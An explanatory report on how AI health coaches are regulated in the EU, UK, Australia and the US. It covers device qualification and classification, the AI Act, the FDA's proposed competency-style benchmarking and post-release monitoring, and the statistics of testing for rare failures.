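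In EU law, a product's intended purpose is the use that the maker describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. Unlike the US regulation, the EU definition does not mention the product's design or the maker's knowledge of how people use it. A company that writes "sleep and fitness" in all of these materials therefore has a stronger defence in the EU than in the United States, at least as the rules are written. An advertisement in which someone asks the coach about chest pain would weaken that defence.

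The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of national authorities, publishes nonbinding advice on applying the definition to software. The group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) lists three criteria: whether the software does more than store, send or look up data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. The coach analyzes one person's data, so the main doubt is whether its purpose is medical.

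The guidance also states that the risk of harm "is not a criterion" for deciding whether software is a device. The EU therefore has no equivalent of the FDA's low-risk test, and giving dangerous advice does not by itself make a wellness coach a device.

The group revised its guidance in June 2025. According to *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), an explanation by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, the revision kept the same basic tests but put more emphasis on a clearly written intended purpose. It also added examples of software that treats or prevents illness. A late draft of the revision, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), lists fitness apps as non-medical. In the same draft, an app that tracks the mood of people with depression and picks exercises for them counts as a device.

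Another example in the draft is software that analyzes physiological measurements, such as arterial stiffness, to prevent illness. This example could cover some claims that the FDA accepts, such as that healthy habits may help reduce the risk of heart disease. If the coach analyzed heart data to help reduce that risk, a European regulator could reasonably call it a device. National authorities decide such borderline cases one at a time, though the European Commission can decide for the whole EU.

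The company might try to keep the symptom feature separate from the rest. EU guidance allows a product to combine medical and non-medical modules, and only the medical ones have to meet the device rules. That works well for a hospital program with separate screens for billing and drug doses, but users of the coach type everything into one box, and the same model answers. Under the May 2025 draft, makers should assess non-medical functions that a medical function depends on, so assessing the symptom feature would probably have to cover how the coach recognizes a symptom in ordinary conversation.

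### How Rule 11 sets the class

If the company offers answers about symptoms as a feature, the coach is very likely a device. The EU has four device classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the regulation sorts software as follows:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
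- Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other device software is in class I.

Read literally, the rule could put the coach in class III, because a decision to stay at home with an irregular heart rhythm could end in a fatal stroke. An illustrative table in the MDCG draft is more lenient in some cases. For critical situations, it puts software that only informs care in class IIa, software that drives care in class IIb, and software that diagnoses or treats in class III.

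By that table, "Dizziness has many causes, so see a doctor today" might be class IIa, while "You have atrial fibrillation" would be class III. The company cannot classify its product by the mildest answer, because the strictest applicable rule decides the class. The class of an open-ended coach therefore depends on the most dangerous kind of question the company offers to answer. The draft gives the example of an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a physician to guide diagnosis, and puts it in class IIb.

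The company should therefore expect at least class IIa. OpenRegulatory describes class I as a small residual category and warns makers against arguing that their products belong in it.

### What class IIa requires

The company needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell a class IIa coach. A notified body is an independent organization that an EU country has designated to assess devices. It examines the company's quality system and technical documentation, and the company pays for the work. Makers of most class I software can assess their own products, according to the European Commission's *Software and apps*.

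The company must also carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering and assessing clinical evidence for its medical claims. It can sometimes rely on data from an equivalent device instead of running a new trial, but few existing products are likely to be equivalent to a coach that discusses almost any symptom. UpDoc's maker obtained US clearance by comparing its insulin coach with an older dose calculator. That approach would be much harder for a general coach in Europe.

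Under the European Union regulation, the company has to monitor how the coach performs after release and write periodic safety reports. The notified body receives these reports, and national authorities can ask for them. The company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The woman's stroke would probably fall under the 10-day limit, compared with 30 days in the United States.

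The regulation also requires makers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents. This requirement could be useful for language models, because a bad answer that appears once in 500 conversations may be easier to notice as a trend than to reproduce. Makers would still need a way to find those answers, since many users would never complain.

### The proposal to loosen the device rules

These requirements may soon become lighter. On December 16, 2025, the Commission published European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device regulation. For coaches, the main changes are:

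- lower risk classes for some software
- less examination by notified bodies of class IIa and IIb devices, which might mean checking the technical documentation of one representative product from a company's whole range
- more ways to show safety and performance with non-clinical data
- 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that do not involve death, serious deterioration in health or a public health threat
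- plans, agreed with the notified body, for later changes to a device

The last change, which resembles the plan the FDA approved for UpDoc, suits frequently updated software. Checking one representative product makes sense for a range of similar thermometers but less sense for a company's range of coaches, because two coaches on the same model can behave differently if their instructions differ.

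Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. National governments must also agree. In June their negotiators supported the aims but needed more work to reach a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Until both sides adopt a final text, the company has to plan for the current rules.

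### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI-enabled device is high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it, so a coach in class IIa or above would be high-risk. A class I coach that its maker can assess alone would not be high-risk on that basis, so moving a coach from class IIa to class I could also remove duties under the AI Act.

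The high-risk requirements do not apply to devices yet. Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. For high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, the requirements apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

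The industry association MedTech Europe had asked for the delay. It did not get separate treatment for medical technology, which remains under both the AI Act and the device rules, according to its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. The Commission's device proposal could still change this by moving device law to a different section of the AI Act's annex. The law firm Taylor Wessing says in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that the aim is to make the device rules the primary framework. The company could therefore spend 2027 preparing for requirements that lawmakers then replace.

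### A European coach that is neither a device nor high-risk

If the company removes the symptom feature and sells the coach only for sleep and fitness, it needs no notified body, clinical evaluation or device incident reports. Other EU and national laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data, may still apply.

The AI Act also has transparency rules that apply regardless of risk class. Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Before the amendments became law, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that this duty would start on August 2, 2026, without an extension. The negotiators' deal set December 2, 2026, as the date for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

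Neither duty involves testing the coach's advice. The dizzy woman already knew she was talking to software, so a notice saying this would not have led her to see a doctor.

Guidance from June 2025 calls for makers of device apps to choose a "Medical Device" category in app stores, separate from health and lifestyle apps, according to a newsletter from OpenRegulatory. This could help users see that a sleep coach is not listed as a medical device, though few are likely to check before asking it about a headache.

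### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, and under an older MHRA guide, health apps that are not devices fall outside the agency's scope. The guidance most relevant to coaches is *Digital mental health technology qualification and classification* (2025), which the MHRA published in February and updated in July. In it, the agency considers a product's purpose and whether it has "sufficient functionality" to be a device.

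The functionality test concerns what the software does. A diary that only stores a user's moods would probably fail it, while a chatbot that composes personal advice would probably pass. Whether most AI coaches count as medical devices would then depend on their purpose. There is a reasonable case for keeping a chatbot outside the device rules if it is offered for everyday stress, but not if it is offered to treat depression.

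The guidance does not cover physical symptoms, but by similar reasoning the company's coach would be a device if the company offered it to work out why someone was dizzy. Its class might differ from its class in the EU, because the guidance deals with the two sets of classification rules separately.

The UK may change its approach to AI in health care more broadly. The MHRA set up a national commission to advise on the subject, and its call for evidence received 761 responses. *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), an article in the trade outlet HTN, reported that 73% of respondents did not consider the current framework sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls often have strong views, so the figure does not measure general opinion.

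The commission's final recommendations, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on September 10. The commission concluded that "current approaches were largely designed for products that are more static", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It proposed staged authorization, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on a British learner driver's car. It also wants continuous monitoring in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

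Staged authorization would suit the company's coach. The MHRA could first allow it for a few thousand users under close monitoring, then for more if the coach reliably recognized urgent symptoms. But a regulator can only stage the release of a product that needs authorization, so the idea would have little effect on a coach that its maker sells for wellness. The recommendations are also not law, and the government has said it will respond separately.

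### Australia

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) defines a device similarly, but since February 25, 2021, the rules have excluded several kinds of software. One exclusion closely fits AI health coaches. According to a TGA summary, it covers "behavioural change or coaching software" for improving general health through factors such as weight, exercise, sun exposure and diet.

The exclusion does not cover software for giving consumers information that would normally need a health professional's interpretation, a limit that matters for conversations with AI health coaches. Under the legal text published by the Australian Government (2021), it also does not cover software for diagnosis, prognosis or decisions about treatment.

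The company's coach could therefore suggest an earlier bedtime or a daily walk. Explaining an abnormal blood test would probably go too far, even if the coach named no disease, because people normally rely on a doctor for that. Listing possible causes of dizziness would probably count as diagnosis. A message that the woman's resting heart rate had risen from 64 to 112 is harder to classify, since anyone can read the numbers but she may need a doctor to interpret them.

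This test suits a language model better than a list of approved marketing phrases does, because it concerns what the coach tells people. But the Australian exclusions generally refer to what the manufacturer intends, so the company could argue that it never meant its sleep coach to discuss dizziness.

Other exclusions cover consumer wellness products that do not deal with serious conditions, and software that helps people manage an existing non-serious condition without suggesting specific treatment. Tracey Duffy, a TGA official, said that excluded products generally are overseen in another way or pose very little risk, according to The Medical Republic's *Digital mental health tools in TGA crosshairs*. For wellness apps, Duffy pointed to oversight by national and state consumer protection agencies. These agencies can act against misleading claims, which is different from testing whether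 a coach recognizes an emergency.

Australia also excludes digital mental health tools that follow established clinical guidelines, provided the software cites and displays those guidelines. The exclusion suits a fixed course of exercises from a published therapy manual, but a language model can display the same manual and then write something that contradicts it.

According to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*, the TGA has since concluded that this exclusion is "no longer appropriate" and needs urgent review. The agency surveyed users of digital mental health tools from December 2025 to February 2026. The TGA's *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2025) states that the findings may inform a public consultation on changing the exclusions. The review concerns mental health tools, so the exclusion for general coaching software may well stay.

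### The four systems compared

The table includes the United States for comparison. It describes how each system would treat the company's coach.

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A medical intended use, judged from claims, design and other evidence | A medical purpose in the maker's own materials | A medical purpose and enough functionality | A medical purpose, unless an exclusion applies |
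| Who examines the evidence before sale? | The FDA, if the device needs premarket review | A notified body for class IIa and above | An approved independent body for higher-risk classes | The TGA, in more depth for higher-risk classes |
| What harm must the maker of a device report? | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Serious incidents, and significant rises in lesser ones | Serious incidents | Deaths, serious injuries and some near misses |
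| Does a wellness claim remove these duties? | Often, if the product is also low-risk | Usually, if all the maker's materials are consistent with it | Usually, if the product has no medical purpose | Only if the coach also stays within an exclusion |

The EU has the largest gap between the requirements for wellness products and those for medical devices. A company that offers its coach for symptoms needs an outside assessment and clinical evidence, and will later have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A competitor that offers a nearly identical coach for well-being avoids all of these requirements by controlling how it describes the product. Strict device rules can therefore make the wellness label more attractive. Easing the rules for class IIa would reduce that incentive, but also the scrutiny that makes device status valuable.

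Australia's coaching exclusion comes closest to depending on what the coach says to users. A regulator could ask the coach to explain an abnormal test result and use the answer as evidence that the product falls outside the exclusion. The answer would be weaker evidence in the EU, where the company could point to its label and instructions.

Some features already differ by country. For example, Google's coach can use medical records in the United States. Device law may be one reason, but privacy law and incompatible record systems could also explain the differences.

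The four systems lead to much the same result on reporting for a wellness coach. If the company keeps its product outside the device rules, those rules do not require it to report the woman's stroke, whether she had it in Boston, Berlin, London or Sydney.

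## The FDA's proposal to test generative AI as clinicians are tested

When an AI health coach counts as a device, its maker and the FDA have to work out how to test it, because they can't try every question a user might ask. In its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the FDA considered adapting the way medicine tests clinicians. A coach would first be given something like an exam, then be tested in conditions closer to real use, and then be checked regularly after release.

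In the 30-page paper, the FDA asks the public 26 questions. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. On the paper's web page, the agency states that it is not proposing policy changes or telling makers what evidence to submit, and that it has not addressed whether it has the legal authority to do either. The paper covers only functions that are already devices and does not settle which coaches count as devices.

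Formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue important guidance until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, accepting the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020. Its reviews of the first open-ended coaches could similarly set the pattern for later ones.

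### Why the FDA looked to medical training

Makers usually test device software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that generative AI may have too wide a range of both for this to be practical. Medical schools can't test a student on every possible patient either, so they test a sample of skills and then supervise the student's work with real patients.

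Several researchers have proposed similar ways to regulate medical AI, including Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, who published a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026. According to Eglovitch, the FDA cites two studies that call for licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA describes its own approach as inspired by medical credentialing only "at a high level". It would still evaluate each device before sale and would not license the software as a practitioner.

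The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who can manage a complicated heart attack can almost certainly recognize a simple one, but a language model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easy one. An AI coach's blind spot also affects everyone who uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients. Unlike a doctor, though, an AI coach can take the same exam thousands of times in a day.

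### Two axes of risk

The FDA's framework places each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows how directive or independent the function is. Crowell & Moring list four positions along it:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a clinician's supervision**, such as starting a set of treatment orders that a clinician oversees.
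- **Fully autonomous action**, such as prescribing a drug with no clinician involved.

The other axis measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only gives information in all three cases. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the stroke drug can be fatal.

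Two of the FDA's ideas would place many coaches higher on the grid. The agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It is also considering whether to place functions that measure something or process a signal higher, because users often cannot check the result. A coach that interprets a wristband's heart readings for its wearer could be placed higher for both reasons.

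The FDA would also judge a conversation by the course it could realistically take. The man who asked about afternoon tiredness got harmless information at first and a diagnosis of sleep apnea four messages later. A maker that classified its coach by the first reply would put it in the wrong category.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The match is imperfect because the FDA's first axis shows how little a human checks the output, which affects the probability of harm, but not how often the output is wrong, which only testing can show. Covington adds that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device Classes I, II and III.

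### The ten benchmarking elements

In the exam stage, called benchmarking, the maker would test the coach on prepared cases rather than patients. The test would cover the finished product, including its instructions, filters and tools, not just the foundation model.

Innolitics lists the ten elements in the paper. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a coach and are not the FDA's.

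| Element | What a test would probe in a coach |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger and escalating | How many messages pass before it tells someone with worsening chest pain to call an ambulance, and whether it sends people with minor aches to the hospital |
| Staying within its scope | Whether a sleep coach starts changing medicines when a user pleads or tries to trick it, and whether it refuses harmless questions |
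| Calibration and deferring to clinicians | Whether it admits that the evidence for a supplement is disputed |
| Clinical knowledge | Whether it knows current guidelines and warns a pregnant user about an unsuitable drug |
| Gathering and analyzing information | Whether it asks about decongestants before blaming high blood pressure on poor sleep |
| Working with numbers | Whether it converts glucose units correctly and questions a heart rate of 400 |
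| Communication | Whether a user with limited reading skills understands the advice, and whether the tone makes people trust it too much |
| Robustness | Whether the advice stays the same when the user rewords the question or asks it after 80 other messages |
| Performance across groups | Whether it understands different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Acting through other software | Whether it notices that an appointment booking failed and asks before doing anything irreversible |

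The FDA would choose the elements that fit a device's intended use and risk, so a coach that cannot book appointments could skip the last one. The second element, which would test whether a coach stays within its maker's stated purpose, is the most relevant to the wellness boundary. But a coach offered only for wellness would normally not have to take that test.

Good results also depend on who writes and grades the exam. The FDA envisions that device makers would set their methods and passing scores in advance, and that graders, including any language models used for grading, would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that qualified outside organizations might run parts of the assessment or maintain the test cases.

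Keeping some cases secret would help, because a foundation model may have seen public test questions during training. The paper lists this as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with unrepresentative cases and scores too high to separate good models from better ones. In remarks summarized by the FDA, Dr. Badano of its device center described evaluation by human experts as clinically relevant but subjective and expensive. Automated grading is cheaper but needs careful oversight.

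Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier step, because acceptance criteria should come from a device's design requirements and the paper does not discuss how a maker should write those requirements for software whose outputs vary. To make "recognizes urgent symptoms" testable, for example, the maker would have to specify which symptoms count, how users might describe them, and how soon the coach must respond.

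### Five ways to confirm performance

Benchmarking cannot show how a coach will do with real people, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, which expose patients to more risk as they become more rigorous:

1. In **retrospective evaluation**, the maker runs the coach on real messages that patients sent in the past. It may add invented cases where real ones are scarce.
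2. In **shadow deployment**, the coach answers live messages, but its replies stay hidden and do not affect care.
3. In **standardized patient interactions**, trained actors describe symptoms to the coach.
4. In **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge how the coach handled real cases. They may or may not know which answers came from software.
5. In a **prospective study**, researchers follow people who use the coach, sometimes in a randomized trial.

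The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Shadow deployment may be hard to arrange for a consumer coach, because a person asking about dizziness at home has no clinician whose work the coach could shadow. The maker would probably need a partner such as a nurse advice line, whose callers may differ from the people who use a wristband's coach.

When a question has no single right answer, the maker needs a benchmark for the coach. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's options include a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The agency recognizes that the result may depend on whether the clinicians are generalists or specialists.

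Either comparison could hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a coach gives better advice than the median doctor in 990 conversations out of 1,000, but in the other ten tells people having heart attacks to rest. Its average score would still look excellent, so its maker would need a separate limit on the most serious errors.

### Checks and changes after release

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could regularly repeat the benchmarks and compare the results with the original passing scores, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual loss of performance as users, data or software change. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, but acknowledges that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

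The FDA's advisers had made more specific suggestions at their November 2024 meeting. These included periodic review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors graded by severity, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The scores from before release would also serve as a baseline for updates. If a maker changed its system prompt, it could rerun the same tests and compare the results. The FDA is considering a range of controls for such changes, from a record in the maker's own files to agency authorization before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan might cover some updates, but a maker cannot easily describe another company's future model in advance.

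The company that supplies the model may also change it without the coach's maker asking. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes. They could require notice in the contract, stay on a fixed version of the model, or run a set of test cases every night, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in October 2024.

### A confidential file on the foundation model

A company that builds an AI health coach on another company's model may know little about that model. In 2024 the FDA's advisers recommended that makers report error rates and hallucination rates (how often a model invents things), but noted that this might be difficult with a third-party model.

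The FDA proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would send the agency confidential information, and coach makers could refer to it in their own submissions if the developer agreed. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of people, safety guardrails and commitments about updates. In MedTech Dive, lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA its recipe without showing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

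A file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the coach's maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The idea's weakness is that filing is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A developer that earns most of its money from customers who use its model for office work and programming may see little reason to explain the model's medical failures to a regulator.

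### One coach on the grid

Suppose a coach for people with type 2 diabetes gives sleep tips, responds to reports of chest pain and tells users when to change their insulin dose. The maker offers the sleep tips as a treatment for insomnia, so they fall under device law, unlike ordinary sleep advice. The FDA has not assigned tests to these functions, and the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Sleep tip | Reply to chest pain | Change of insulin dose |
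|---|---|---|---|
| How directive | Mildly action-directing | Strongly action-directing | Strongly action-directing |
| Consequences of an error | Usually limited | Severe | Severe |
| Benchmarking | 300 cases, including shift workers and people with signs of sleep apnea | 3,000 cases of dangerous chest pain and 1,000 of harmless pain | Every dosing rule, plus 3,000 readings that users speak or type |
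| Clinical confirmation | Retrospective evaluation of real sleep questions | Actors first, then clinician adjudication of real cases | Prospective study of glucose levels and episodes of low blood sugar |
| Monitoring | Repeat the cases after each update | Clinicians review conversations that mention chest symptoms | Compare each dose with the clinician's plan |

The sleep tip needs the least evidence because a bad one will usually cause nothing worse than a poor night's sleep. It can do more harm if the user's tiredness comes from an untreated disease, so the test includes signs of sleep apnea.

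The chest pain test includes harmless cases to check whether the coach sends people to the hospital needlessly. Actors are useful here because they can start with "a bit of heartburn" and mention arm pain only if the coach asks.

How an insulin coach should be tested depends largely on what calculates the dose. If a fixed algorithm does, as in UpDoc, the maker can check its arithmetic exactly and concentrate on whether the language model records readings correctly. If the language model chooses the dose itself, a prospective study is much easier to justify. If the coach could also send the dose straight to an insulin pump, it would move from giving information to taking action.

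### How many tests a rare failure requires

The figure of 3,000 comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a coach mishandles dangerous chest pain at an unknown rate *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

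A maker that runs 300 tests without a failure can therefore support a claim that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100. It needs about 3,000 failure-free tests (2,995 by the exact formula) to support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for less than 1 in 10,000.

With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 tests would support only a failure rate below about 1.6 in 1,000, and the maker would need roughly 4,700 tests to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. The maker also cannot keep repeating the whole exam until the coach passes every test. A coach that really fails once in 1,000 times has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, but over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%. This is a good reason to fix the number of tests in advance and report every attempt.

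Grading errors also weaken the result. If a human or AI grader misses one in five bad replies, 3,000 tests with no bad replies detected support the claim that fewer than 1 in 800 replies are bad, rather than fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Even a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for a popular product. If 50,000 users a year reported dangerous chest pain, the coach would mishandle about 50 of them.

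### Why repeated prompts may not be independent

The calculation assumes that each test gives new information, but repeating a prompt may give very little. Suppose a maker writes 60 chest pain cases and runs each one 50 times, again for a total of 3,000 tests. If the coach responds to a given case the same way every time, the 3,000 tests give no more information than 60 would, and the upper bound is about 5%.

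Real models are in between, because their replies vary but not randomly. A common correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ measures how similar results are within a case, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 118 independent ones, and finding no failures supports a failure rate below about 1 in 40. The correction is rough when there are no failures, since the maker then has to estimate ρ from other data.

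Failures do cluster in practice, as they did around the two asthma cases in the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health.

Rewording a test case is better than repeating it, but the versions may all leave out the same symptoms. An AI model could write 1,000 paraphrases of one heart attack case in minutes, all mentioning pain in the left arm. A coach that relied on that detail would pass every one, then miss the heart attack of a woman who reports only nausea and a sore jaw. The maker needs many different cases, preferably from several writers and from real messages. Repeated runs still help show how consistent the coach is on each case.

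The test cases must also resemble what users write, and the maker must test the version it sells, because three thousand tests without a failure on last month's model are weak evidence about the current one.

### What people told the FDA

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on the competing advice in them. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

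Provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools they make. That argument is even stronger for a coach people use at home, because no clinician is there to catch a mistake.

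The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported using two axes but said the FDA had not given makers a consistent way to place a device on those axes. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It also objected to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and preferred tests of the specific tasks a device performs. This is partly a dispute about words, since two of the Chamber's example tasks, gathering information and recognizing when to escalate, are also among the FDA's ten elements.

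The Chamber also urged the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because its user is a patient. It argued, correctly, that a tool that prepares information for a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. But it also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Most AI coaches have no such reviewer, so this criterion would put many of their replies about symptoms high on the grid.

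The Chamber's warning about sharp boundaries is more persuasive. It argued that if a small difference in how a maker describes a device greatly changes its obligations, companies will design products to fit the boundary rather than to address the risk. The sharpest boundary is between devices and wellness products, and the FDA's grid leaves it just as sharp. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig.

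Device companies have disagreed about how much they need from the FDA. Sharif Vakili of UpDoc praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without federal leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules. Elad Walach, chief executive of the medical imaging company Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. In an earlier round of comments, the device industry group AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough tools, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

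Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more scrutiny of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper does not propose this, because it covers only products that meet the definition of a medical device.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's work. U.S. states license doctors, so an exam modelled on medical licensing could blur the division between state and federal regulators. Lenz expects fewer legal problems with the tests before release, which seem to fit existing procedures, than with the monitoring, which may require new powers.

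### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it closely after release.

Innolitics argues most forcefully for accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before release examines one version of the model in one group of people, and a small company must pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring continues as the model changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, Innolitics proposed nightly checks for drift as a reason for the agency to require less evidence before release.

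Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, so it has a commercial interest in a cheaper route to market, but its point about changing models is sound.

The main objection is that users bear the risk while the maker looks for failures. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards were looser than they should be. She said vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening". Before the paper appeared, the National Health Council, a patient group, had argued that the FDA should grant flexibility only if it also required strong monitoring.

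Monitoring can also miss the failures that matter most. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 concerns dangerous chest pain, and the coach mishandles 1% of those. If clinicians review 10,000 conversations at random, they will see about five chest pain cases and have only a 5% chance of finding a mistake. If they search for chest pain and review 300 such conversations, the chance rises to 95%. Even then, an average of three people in those 300 conversations will already have received bad advice, and the maker may never learn what happened to them.

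The trade makes more sense for some kinds of evidence than for others. Testing with thousands of invented emergencies costs relatively little and endangers nobody, so there is little reason to postpone it. A long prospective study is much more expensive and may be out of date by the time it ends. Monitoring could reasonably replace the study for a low-risk function such as the sleep tip. But if a language model chooses insulin doses, relying on monitoring would mean learning whether the doses were safe only after patients had taken them.

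The FDA may not let data collected after release fill gaps in the earlier evidence. Lenz notes that previous guidance already allowed this for some gaps, but that the device center has been reluctant to accept such data in practice.

### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of the trade in its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. Companies in the pilot can collect data from real use while they are exempt from premarket authorization.

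The pilot includes products built on generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Dexcom had also announced that its AI-powered glucose program would take part. Joining the pilot does not mean that the FDA has found a product safe or effective.

TEMPO could provide evidence on whether monitoring works if participating companies record missed emergencies as well as health improvements, and track people who stop using the product. A therapy service that measured only the moods of users who stayed would probably look better than it was. The pilot is for companies that offer their products for medical purposes, so it will not produce the same data on coaches sold for wellness.

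## Rules and proposals for coaches that are not devices

A coach that is not regulated as a medical device still has to comply with other laws. Alexandra Sumner's article in Bloomberg Government lists bans on deceptive marketing, state consumer protection law, privacy law and product liability. State attorneys general, consumer agencies, courts and sometimes private individuals enforce these laws, so no single body is responsible for enforcing all of them.

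Suppose a company sells a sleep and fitness coach as a wellness product. A 52-year-old man tells it that his chest has felt tight since he carried the shopping upstairs, and that he probably pulled a muscle. The coach agrees and suggests a warm shower and an early night. In fact he is having a heart attack, and he doesn't call an ambulance until morning. Suppose the coach makes this mistake in 2% of conversations in which someone with dangerous chest pain offers a harmless explanation for it.

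### Scientific support for health claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising, whether or not the FDA considers a product a device. According to the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a company must have scientific support for a health claim before publishing it. Claims of a health benefit generally require a randomized controlled trial. The guidance covers health apps, but it is staff advice and not binding law.

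The FTC judges an advertisement by what reasonable consumers understand from it, not by what the company intended, so a disclaimer often won't help. In one example from the guidance, a company promises that its app will clear acne with flashing lights, but adds in the description that the app is for entertainment only and does not treat any condition. FTC staff consider this disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim.

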